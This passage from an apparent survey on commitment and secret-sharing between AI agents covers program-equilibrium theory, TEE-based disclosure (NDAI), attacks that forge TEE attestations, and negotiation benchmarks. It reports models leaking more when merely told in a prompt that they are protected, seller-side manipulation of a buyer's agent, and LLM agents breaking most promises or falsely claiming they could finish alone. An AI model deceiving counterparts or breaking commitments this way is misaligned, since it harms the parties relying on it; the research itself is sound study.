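| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1% | 10,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 5% | 420 |
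| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10% | 110 |

If the number of simulations doubled at each of thousands of levels, no computer could finish. Cooper and colleagues found that a related program of theirs always stops but has an infinite expected running time for small e. They solved this by storing and reusing results, which works because most simulations at a level are duplicates. The same method should work here, since simulations at one level also share their random numbers.

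The bound is often pessimistic because it assumes that a punished deviator does no worse than under the agreement. In the war example, the challenger can get at most 115, by taking the whole territory and attacking the right site. If it got 115 whenever it escaped punishment and 52 otherwise, it would average about 53 with e = 0.01 and 64 with e = 0.1. The agreement gives it 62, so it has no reason to deviate when e = 0.01.

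But the bound doesn't limit what an honest party loses, only what a deviator gains. With probability e, the program discloses its owner's secret to any counterpart, even one that has promised nothing. If e is 0.01 and a rival can restart the exchange 100 times with new random numbers, it has a 63% chance of learning the secret at least once. Anyone using such a program would have to limit the number of attempts.

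Sharing the source code also risks letting the other side read the private information directly from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that makes decisions separate from the private data, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box. They leave open how to build the program with neural networks, though they think learned strategies could replace its fixed decisions.

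### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that the parties agree on how likely each type is before any of them learns its own type. Some agreements work well without this assumption. The offers of 30 and 70 leave the challenger 10 points better off than war whether the army is weak or strong, so the challenger's beliefs about the army don't matter. Offers of 50 and 60 would beat war for the challenger only if it put the chance of a strong army at 1/3 or more. An agent may not even know what types an agent from another developer could have, let alone how likely each one is.

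The parties also need a random signal that they all trust. For the theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that everyone could use the same natural source of randomness. The program also needs a way to give each level of simulation its own numbers without revealing the level.

Cooper and colleagues showed that in games without private information, simulation-based programs with access to shared randomness can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minmax value. Programs without shared randomness cannot always do so. One counterexample is a game with three pirates and 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does.

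Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases the choice on a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations, so each of the others sees either constant defection or none at all. Without a shared signal, the two see this independently, and both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. One lawyer is not enough to stop a defector. The first pirate therefore averages

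9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others responded by defecting instead, it would still average about 10.66.

The theorem protects an agreement against only one deviator at a time. If two of three parties switch devices together, the agreed device still carries out some punishment, but that punishment may not make them worse off. They might plan this, or two developers might introduce the same bug.

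Punishment must also be certain, even when it hurts the punisher. Under the agreement the challenger gets 62, which is less than the 68 it could expect from making its low offer without devices. It accepts only because the defender's device would refuse any other offer. If the challenger offered 25 anyway, a weak defender would have to fight and get only 20. A person might accept the 25 instead, but a device that binds its owner would not. Both countries would be worse off, even if the challenger had deviated by mistake.

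The punishment must work against every type as well, because the punishers may not know which type they face. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies games that have such a "uniform" punishment, including those in which people contribute to a public good. In these games, patient players can reach any outcome they could sustain through repeated play by making a cooperative agreement in a single game, but some outcomes of such agreements can't be sustained through repeated play. Repeated play is therefore not a full substitute for commitment when players have private information.

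Finally, the parties must agree on the target beforehand, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they should choose. All the terms in this table are equilibria of the war game with devices.

| Offer to a weak defender | Offer to a strong defender | Challenger's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 60 | 72 |
| 22 | 65 | 69.4 |
| 30 | 70 | 62 |

If the challenger's device contains the first set of terms and the defender's contains the last, the devices don't match. Each then punishes the other, and the countries go to war although both wanted peace. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses this with programs that can renegotiate, replacing a bad outcome with one at least as good for everyone. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of that work, sufficiently transparent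 agents can guarantee that each side does no worse than it would under the trade it likes least, and they plausibly have individual reasons to do so.

DiGiovanni no longer assumes that agents will reach an equilibrium. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), agents can commit at different times and in stages, and may be unable to verify each other's source code. An agent may also deliberately avoid learning what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first to a high demand. The model leaves out private information, so it doesn't show whether conditional disclosure would still work under these looser assumptions. DiGiovanni expects that including it would not change which remedies look most promising.

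*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such commitment devices require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical and may leave different agents' devices incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves call their framework an idealised standard, and say that no present-day institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability it requires. Payments require less transparency, but nobody has yet shown that they solve the same problem. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) proves that players who take turns committing to small payments can reach any outcome that maximises their total payoff and leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, and the paper leaves the case of private information open.

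## Carrying out the disclosure in sealed hardware or with cryptography

DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices disclose a secret only to a counterpart that has bound itself not to exploit it. To build one, the parties need a place where their agents can examine the secret but not take it out. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can serve as that place, and cryptography can provide some of the same protection without special hardware.

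### Selling a secret

A buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, but once it has seen the information, it no longer needs to pay. This problem is called Arrow's paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962. Suppose the sensor supplier has invented a manufacturing process that makes sensors last twice as long, and offers to sell it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer will not pay for a process it knows nothing about. But if the supplier explains the process, the manufacturer can take the explanation to another factory without paying. The supplier expects this, so it does not explain the process, and no sale takes place.

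Patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) work only after the fact, because the owner has to notice the misuse, prove it and sue. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose a way to prevent the misuse instead:

1. Each side decides whether to send an agent into a TEE. If either refuses, the seller reveals nothing.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the secret.
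3. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the buyer receives the secret and the seller receives the payment. If either agent walks away, or time runs out, the TEE deletes everything.

Suppose the new process is worth $0.8 million, and the supplier could realise only a fifth of that, $0.16 million, alone. A deal creates a gain of $0.64 million. The agents split it equally, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so each side gains $0.32 million. The price is $0.48 million, which is the $0.16 million the supplier could have realised alone plus its $0.32 million share of the gain. In general, if the supplier could realise a fraction α of the value alone, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the value.

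The seller has no reason to withhold anything from its agent, because it earns 0.02 on its own from each 0.1 of value it withholds, compared with 0.06 if it sells. Under the paper's assumptions, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium.

A buyer might try to get a lower price by visibly capping its agent's budget at 0.2. The seller would still do better by accepting 0.2 for the whole invention than by keeping its 0.16, and the buyer would keep 0.6. But Stephenson and colleagues point out that the seller can respond by revealing less. At the usual rate, 0.2 buys only 0.33 of the invention's 0.8. The seller could sell that part and use the rest itself, ending up with about 0.29. The buyer would then gain 0.13, instead of the 0.32 it would gain without the cap. This works only if the invention can be sold in parts.

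The TEE cannot guarantee the exchange by itself, because whoever owns the machine can switch it off. Allen and colleagues distinguish a TEE's confidentiality and integrity from availability, which is a strength of blockchains. The design therefore uses a smart contract to release the payment and the secret together.

Even with a perfect TEE, the buyer learns whether its agent rejected the deal, and the buyer wrote that agent's instructions. The buyer could tell the agent to reject any process that uses a particular alloy, then infer from a rejection that the seller's process may use it. One rejection reveals little, but a buyer that can return with new instructions can ask a series of yes-or-no questions this way, so the seller should limit the number of sessions.

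The buyer's agent must also be able to judge the secret from inside the TEE. It can run software or test a dataset there, but it cannot build a sensor or carry out a physical process. For those, it would have to rely on a description and on test results from a source the buyer trusts.

Several of the paper's authors work at Pantera Capital or Flashbots, so they have a commercial interest in this technology.

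### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also ask how accurate the buyer's agent has to be. In their model, a secret is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer's agent misses the correct price by a random amount between −E and +E. The seller's agent refuses any offer below the correct price.

With a seller's share of 60%, as in the example, the buyer gains 0.2 on average from a correctly priced deal. When an offer is too high, the average overpayment is E/2, so the buyer breaks even at E = 0.4. A budget cap of 0.6, the correct price for the most valuable possible secret, raises the break-even point to E = 0.6, so the mechanism can still work with errors that large.

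Breaking even is a low standard, though. At E = 0.4 with the cap, the buyer's average gain works out at about 0.02, a ninth of what it would be without errors. The paper says the two safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade, but in its model half of all deals fail, however small the errors are, because half of all offers are too low.

An agent can compensate for small errors by raising its offers slightly. If E is 0.02, an agent that adds 0.02 to every offer never falls short, and the buyer gains 0.18 on average instead of 0.095. For very large errors, according to the paper's calculation, even a small addition costs the buyer more than it brings in, unless the seller's share is below one half.

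Random errors are also easier to handle than errors the seller causes deliberately. The seller's agent supplies most of what the buyer's agent reads, so a dishonest seller could search for a description that makes the secret look more valuable than it is. The budget cap matters more against this kind of manipulation because it limits the buyer's loss whatever the cause of the error.

### Whether language models act on the protection

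The seller gains from a TEE only if its agent shares information more freely inside one. A language model's only evidence about the hardware it is running on is its input, which might include a sentence claiming that the environment is secure or the result of checking an attestation.

In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to each kind of evidence. Each model played a seller's agent whose counterpart asked for the full technical details of an invention. Its instructions were to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, and they included a summary of the NDAI proposal. The researchers ran each model five times on every combination of 10 inventions and four situations, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

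| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told it is in a TEE | Told so, and the check passes | Told so, but the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
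| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

The claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half, although anyone can write it into a prompt. A failed check made every model more guarded than the claim alone did. A successful check hardly changed the average, because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

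The second half of that conclusion may be too harsh. The situations with a check also gave the model a tool and an order to use it, so comparing them with the bare claim mixes the effect of the result with the effect of using a tool. The last two situations differ only in the result, and all ten models revealed more when the check passed. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically revealed nothing after either result, which could mean the tool call disrupted their replies. The researchers also scored only the agent's first reply, and an agent that holds something back then may be bargaining.

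The scores are more worrying for agents that disclose too much. GPT-5.2 revealed more than half of the invention after learning that it had no protection, and 0.44 of it after the check failed. A principal should therefore not let the model decide whether to disclose. Ordinary software can check the attestation and release the secret only if it passes. This would stop an agent from revealing a secret in an unprotected setting. It wouldn't help with overcautious agents, which would still share too little in a protected setting.

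No agent in the experiment ran in a real TEE, and the tool returned a scripted answer. Researchers could not have read the replies to score them if the agents had run in a real TEE. Bottazzi and Park had earlier let language models negotiate privately in this way in the board game Diplomacy. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances and sent fewer messages, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

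### Committing to forget

The TEE solves Arrow's paradox by making the buyer's agent forget what it saw. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats such forgetting as a commitment device in itself. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen and done. This is reasonable for people, who cannot forget on purpose, but an agent can do so if its only record of a conversation is inside a TEE whose program deletes it.

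Schlegel and Sun model the ability as a pill that erases chosen memories. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see the player take it. In a sale of information, the buyer pays a third party, inspects the information, and can get its money back only after taking the pill. The buyer may want the seller to take one too, so that the seller can't sell the same information to a rival.

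Forgetting could also help in the war example. Suppose the inspectors are agents that report only whether the army is strong and then forget the rest. The challenger never learns which site is weak, so it doesn't have to promise not to attack that site.

Another of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, concerns a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same each day and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A shop that remembers the customer will raise the price on the second day if the customer bought on the first, so the customer is reluctant to buy on the first day. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day. Customers with values of at least 0.6 buy and face a price of 0.6 the next day, while the others wait and face 0.3 again. The shop's average revenue is

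0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the shop forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days and customers have no reason to hide their values. Half of them buy each day, so the shop earns 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 over the two days. Forgetting has the same effect for the shop as a binding promise about future prices.

If the shop forgets, however, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and the combined gain falls from 0.775 to 0.75. A party that can choose what to forget will choose what benefits itself, which may reduce the combined gain.

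Being able to forget can also help in haggling. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer and a carpet seller who each pretend to be too stubborn to compromise, and waste time until one gives in. If the buyer can forget how long the haggling has lasted, the seller gains nothing by holding out, because the buyer no longer notices the delay. In the equilibrium they construct, the seller accepts the buyer's opening offer. This assumes that only the buyer can forget.

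A buyer normally keeps the information it buys and can use it as often as it likes. A seller that wants to allow only a single use needs a one-time program, which runs once and then destroys the secret inside it. The manufacturer could, for example, pay to evaluate one design using the supplier's private data without receiving the data. According to Schlegel and Sun, practical versions of such programs also need TEEs.

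### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

A TEE's provider might break into its own machine if the secret is valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues suggest spreading the secret over TEEs from several providers, so that any k of the TEEs together can recover it but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. Providers would then have to collude to steal it.

Let p be the chance that somebody detects a given provider's breach, independently of the others. If k providers collude, the chance that nobody detects any of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. They then share the secret's value ω, so each gets ω/k. If somebody does detect them, each pays a penalty C in fines and lost business. Collusion does not pay if

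(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C,

which means that the secret is safe as long as

ω ≤ kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the chance of escaping detection is 0.8³ = 0.512. The limit is 3 × 0.488/0.512, or about 2.9 times the penalty. With a single provider it would be a quarter of the penalty, and with five about ten times. The paper gives the same limit, but the inequality printed before it uses pᵏ as the chance of detection, which would make large conspiracies harder to catch than small ones.

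If the secret is worth more than the limit, the seller can reveal only part of it. Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 and the limit is 0.5. The seller reveals 0.5 worth of the invention for a price of 0.3 and keeps the rest, which is worth 0.06 to the seller without a deal. Its total is 0.36, which is less than the 0.48 it would get by selling the whole invention but more than the 0.16 it would get by keeping all of it.

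Stephenson and colleagues estimate that five large cloud providers could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion when any three of them together can recover it. They put the penalty at $7.5 billion per provider, a fifth of the estimated value of the whole market for such services, and p at only 0.5%. They also assume that conspiracies are much easier to detect than separate breaches, so that three colluding providers are as likely to be caught as nine acting independently. Without that assumption, the limit falls to about $340 million. The limit applies to the total value of everything the providers could steal at once, so a hundred secrets worth $10 million each would already reach $1 billion.

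Spreading a secret over several providers is difficult in practice because the buyer's agent has to read the whole secret to value it. If one TEE puts the pieces together, an attacker can get the secret by breaking that TEE alone. To avoid this, the TEEs would have to run the agent jointly through secure multi-party computation, which is far too slow for current language models.

### Attacks on the hardware

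In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine and, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), control of its operating system, both of which the machine's owner has. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with an older generation of memory, while TEE.fail also defeats the latest Intel and AMD products.

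Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that the attack needs less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted the attestation-signing keys from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated fully up to date, and could then produce valid attestations for programs running with no protection. They also passed the attestation for Nvidia's protected AI processors while running the work unprotected, and recovered secret keys from a program inside an AMD TEE. They obtained the master key for Secret, a blockchain network that relies on TEEs to keep its contracts confidential.

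A buyer that could forge attestations would defeat the NDAI arrangement. It could host the supposed TEE on its own premises, show the seller a forged attestation that passes verification, and read the secret as soon as the seller's agent revealed it. The seller would have little chance of detecting the breach, and in the formula above the protected value falls to zero as p does. If the smart contract released money in response to an attested message, a dishonest seller could also forge a report that the agents had agreed.

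Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their TEEs protect against, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations. Intel repeats its position in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot correct the weakness in existing processors with a software update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

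Users therefore need to know who controls the machine as well as which program it runs. An ordinary attestation does not show who controls the machine, because the same processor produces equally valid attestations in a guarded data centre and in an attacker's garage. Sakurai, of the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A user checks that the identifier in the attestation matches the one in the certificate, so an attacker can't pass off another machine as one of the organisation's. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers.

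These certificates do not protect against the organisation itself, or against anyone it lets into the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, concludes that users of each of the three largest cloud providers have to trust the provider, regardless of the hardware's security guarantees. Governments can also compel providers to cooperate in secret. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Two companies in one country may accept that risk, but rival governments probably would not.

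The review also points out that if several operators run the same program, one honest operator can expose a wrong result, but if each holds a full copy of the secret, any one of them can leak it. Parties who mainly want to be sure that the agreed program ran should therefore add independent operators, while those who mainly want secrecy should use as few as possible or split the secret among the operators.

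### Using cryptography instead

Cryptographic methods don't depend on who owns the machine. The supplier could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its process has a certain property. Homomorphic encryption lets someone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the manufacturer could also run its own tests on an encrypted design and learn only the results.

With either method, a buyer learns only what somebody thinks to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. The proof is correct, but the item is an elephant. If the buyer could look at the whole item, it would immediately know what else to ask. With only separate proofs, it has to guess, and each question requires more computation.

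The answers can also be valuable in themselves. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without any details, because they could have stopped pursuing dead ends. Similarly, the manufacturer's engineers learn that their problem has a solution if they see proof that a sensor can last twice as long at the same cost. If the buyer asks enough questions, it may learn most of the secret without paying for it.

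Secure multi-party computation avoids this by keeping the answers hidden as well. The agents could jointly examine the whole secret, and the parties would learn only whether there is a deal and at what price. But if outside parties hold some of the pieces, they might refuse to complete the deal unless they get a share of it. Indistinguishability obfuscation would instead hide a secret inside a program that anyone could run but nobody could reverse-engineer. Stephenson and colleagues consider it still largely theoretical.

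| Method | What the other side learns | Cost | What the parties must rely on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That each proven statement is true | About a minute for a very small neural network | A trusted source for the underlying data, and the right questions |
| Homomorphic encryption | The result of each test | Heavy computation for every test | The right questions, and whoever holds the key to decrypt only the agreed results |
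| Secure multi-party computation | The agreed result and whatever follows from it | Minutes per word for a small language model | A limit on how many participants collude |
| TEE | The agreed result, or everything if someone breaks the hardware | A few per cent more computing time | The chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access |

The choice of method depends mainly on how much computation the disclosure needs. Multi-party computation can compare two price limits with little computation, and a zero-knowledge proof suits a single certified figure. If a language model has to read and judge a whole invention, only a TEE is currently fast enough. The parties should then put the TEE in a data centre that neither controls, and keep the value of the secrets inside well below what the operator would lose by stealing them.

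## Agreeing on terms and writing the contract

Even with devices that bind both sides and protect their secrets, the two sides still have to decide which deal to make. The sensor companies could enforce the lopsided promise that gives the supplier 4.2 points as easily as the even one that gives each company 3. After choosing, they have to write the terms so that the court or program that enforces them does what the companies meant.

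### When both sides want to be fair

Two agents can disagree about terms even if neither is greedy. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier are choosing among three delivery schedules. Frequent deliveries save the manufacturer storage space but cost the supplier more. If they don't reach a deal, each gets 1 point.

| Schedule | Manufacturer | Supplier | Total | Smaller of the two gains over no deal | Product of the gains |
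| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Fortnightly | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 10 |
| Monthly | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

An agent that maximizes the total payoff will propose weekly deliveries. One that gives priority to the side that gains least will propose monthly deliveries, and one that follows the Nash bargaining solution will propose fortnightly deliveries. Both companies prefer any of the three to no deal, so a commitment device could support any of them in equilibrium. But if the manufacturer's agent binds itself to accept only weekly deliveries and the supplier's agent binds itself to accept only monthly ones, each company gets a payoff of 1.

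Letting one company pay the other solves only part of the problem. The companies could choose weekly deliveries, which create the most value, and have the manufacturer pay the supplier 3 points so that each ends up with 5. But the manufacturer may argue that it deserves more than half because it built the factory that makes weekly deliveries so valuable. The companies would then be arguing about the payment instead of the schedule.

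*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) argues that researchers had mostly tested cooperation in games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can agree on. When a game has several, agents that learned different standards can each treat the other's idea of cooperation as cheating and punish it. The paper proposes training agents that can follow more than one standard, which significantly increased cooperation in its experiments. If the manufacturer's agent accepted weekly or fortnightly deliveries and the supplier's accepted monthly or fortnightly ones, they would settle on fortnightly. But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. If the manufacturer knows that the supplier's agent will accept any of the three schedules, it has no reason to offer anything but weekly deliveries.

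### Procedures for choosing terms

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, make the choice of terms part of the game. In their Markov Commitment Games, agents go through three stages before anything happens:

1. Each agent proposes what it will do.
2. Each agent sees the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all of them commit, they must act as proposed. Otherwise, everyone is free to act as they like.

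Suppose both companies in the sensor deal propose to cooperate. A company that commits gets 3 if the other also commits and 1 if it doesn't, while a company that refuses gets 1 either way, so a company never does worse by committing than by refusing. If the supplier instead proposes to ship bad sensors, the buyer refuses and both get 1, so the supplier gains nothing. Neither side has to read the other's code, but they need a mechanism that binds both at the same moment.

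Zhu and colleagues' agents learned by reinforcement learning what to propose and when to commit, so nobody had to design a contract for them. In games that mixed common and conflicting interests, they learned faster and earned more than agents trained with the other methods tested. The procedure filters out deals that leave any agent worse off than no deal. All three delivery schedules pass that filter, so an agent can still hold out for its favourite by refusing the other two.

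The rule that nobody is bound until everybody agrees also helps when one company needs several contracts. Suppose a manufacturer needs sensors from one supplier and chips from another for a product that sells for 10. Each part costs its supplier 2 to make, and the companies always split equally whatever gain is still at stake. If the manufacturer has already signed to buy the sensors for 4, it must pay that sum whether or not it gets the chips. The chip deal is then worth 10 − 2 = 8. The chip supplier gets half of that on top of its cost of 2, so the chips cost 6 and the manufacturer is left with nothing, a problem economists call hold-up.

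Duffie and Wang show in *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* that a smart contract can eliminate hold-up if it makes each set of terms binding only once every firm has approved the terms offered to it. In the example, failing to agree on chips would then cancel the sensor purchase too, so the chip deal is worth only 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. The chips sell for 4, and each of the three companies gains 2.

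Cognizant's arbiter chooses the terms for the agents. It always sets the price midway between the two sides' limits, so if a buyer will pay at most $1,000 and a seller will accept no less than $910, they trade at $955. If both sides accept this rule in advance, they can argue only about the limits they report.

Each side gains by misstating its limit as long as the deal survives, which brings back the problem of many equilibria. Suppose both sides know each other's true limits and both report $930, so they trade at that price. If the buyer reported a higher limit it would pay more, and if it reported a lower one it would lose the deal. The seller would receive less by reporting a lower limit and lose the deal by reporting a higher one. The same is true at any price from $910 to $1,000, so each of those prices is an equilibrium. If the buyer reports $940 and the seller reports $950, they lose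 a deal worth $90 between them. When the limits are private, misstating them prevents some worthwhile deals, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Cognizant's demonstration is a vendor's own example with honest reports, so it is not evidence about agents that have learned how the rule works.

### What a contract leaves out

Once the agents agree, somebody has to write down the terms, but no contract covers everything that could happen. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a contract can be incomplete. It may allow several courses of action without choosing between them, as when a supplier promises to deliver "in spring". Or it may require something that turns out to be impossible, for example because a flood has closed the supplier's factory.

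*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why people get by with incomplete contracts. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over if that is quicker. The paper is about the relationship between an AI system and its designer, but the same problem can arise between two trading agents if either assumes that anything the contract doesn't forbid is allowed.

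The form of the contract affects who fills the gaps.

| Form | What it can express | Who interprets it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural language | Almost anything, including standards such as "reasonable care" | A court, an arbitrator or a language model | A certain answer in advance, because two readers may disagree |
| Structured terms, such as a list of prices, quantities and dates | Whatever the template has a field for | Any program that knows the template | Everything without a field |
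| Code | Any rule that a program can compute from the data it receives | The computer that runs it | Anything the author did not foresee or the program cannot observe |

Suppose a flood causes a supplier to deliver less than it promised. A contract in natural language can require the supplier to make up the shortfall within a reasonable time, and an arbitrator can consider the flood when deciding what is reasonable. A structured contract might have a field for the number of weeks allowed. If the shortfall remained after that, a program would pay the deposit to the buyer regardless of the flood.

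A simple clause for handling failures can make a contract much more reliable. Suppose a supplier owes five deliveries and each has a 10% chance of falling short, independently of the others. A contract that ends at the first shortfall survives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the contract instead lets the buyer deduct the missing goods from its next payment, and ends only when two deliveries in a row fall short, it survives about 96% of the time.

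Parties may also want to change the terms after signing. Vatiero (2024), in *The "Dark Side" of Smart Contracts*, argues that smart contracts can raise the cost of doing business because they make it harder to adapt a deal when a change would benefit everyone. One compromise is to put a legal contract around the code. *Agent TCP/IP* (2025) proposes this for agents, with the program handling terms such as royalty payments and the legal system dealing with assets the program cannot reach. The design is plausible, but the paper reports no trial of it.

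### When a program carries out the contract

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared forms of contract in a board game called CT-Bench. Two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing. The researchers told each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if doing so would benefit it.

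On 20 of the 80 boards, both agents could finish alone. On another 20, neither could, and on the remaining 40, only the red agent could. In the main version of the game, an agent could promise to pay for some of the other's later steps but could break the promise when the time came. Before play began, the agents could also negotiate one of three contracts:

- In the tile contract, they listed the squares that each would pay for on the other's behalf. A program made those payments automatically, and an agent that had run out of the chips it owed scored zero.
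- In the natural-language contract, they negotiated about the same thing but made no list. Before each move, a language model acting as judge reread the conversation and decided whether the agreement covered that move.
- In the points contract, each agent promised the other up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal, and a program transferred them at the end.

Six models from four providers played against copies of themselves. In an additional version of the game, agents could swap chips immediately. The table shows the average share of the highest possible joint score, then the share of games in which both agents finished.

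| Contract | Promises to pay later | Immediate swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77%, 60% | 81%, 65% |
| Points | 78%, 62% | 82%, 66% |
| Natural language | 75%, 57% | 73%, 53% |
| Tile list | 89%, 79% | 84%, 71% |

The tile contract helped most when agents would otherwise have had to rely on promises. The theory predicts this, because agents that swap chips on the spot have less need to trust each other.

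The natural-language contract did worse than no contract, seemingly because of how agents behaved after signing it. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a tile contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed 4 between them, so they had to make further deals during play. Agents with a tile contract made 1.4 further deals per game, while those with a natural-language contract made only 0.7. When agents declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time under the natural-language contract and 74% under the tile contract. The tile contract's list of squares may make it easier to see which ones are missing.

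The judge could also be part of the problem. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, but checking approved moves would not detect valid claims that the judge had rejected.

In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, one agent made mistakes in its draft proposals. The first offered a red chip for a blue square. A later one left out a square that the other agent had to cross, so that agent would have lost its whole score. The other agent noticed both mistakes, but it also claimed that it could finish without help, which was false on that board.

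A smaller test is the most relevant to agents from different developers. It paired GPT-4.1 with Qwen-3-30B on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first and there was no contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Enforcement through a tile contract helped both agents, raising Qwen's average to 65.2 and GPT-4.1's to 48.5.

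The contracts divided the gains unevenly. On boards where only the red agent could finish alone, the tile contract raised the blue agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the red agent's. Points contracts let the stronger side bargain harder. In a separate test on these boards, GPT-4.1 playing red was promised a net 12.9 points when both agents could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 when they could not.

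Agents can also turn their agreement into code themselves. ARIA, a British public research funder, supported a project on this by Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that agents negotiated useful contracts and deployed them as smart contracts on a blockchain. He thinks agents can negotiate in seconds what takes companies months or years, and hopes to extend the method to groups of up to 1,000 agents. The interview gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that agents can complete the whole process, but not that the code usually matches what they agreed. Marro also describes the resulting enforcement as impossible to undermine, which is too strong because a smart contract also executes any drafting mistakes.

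### When the agents can break the contract

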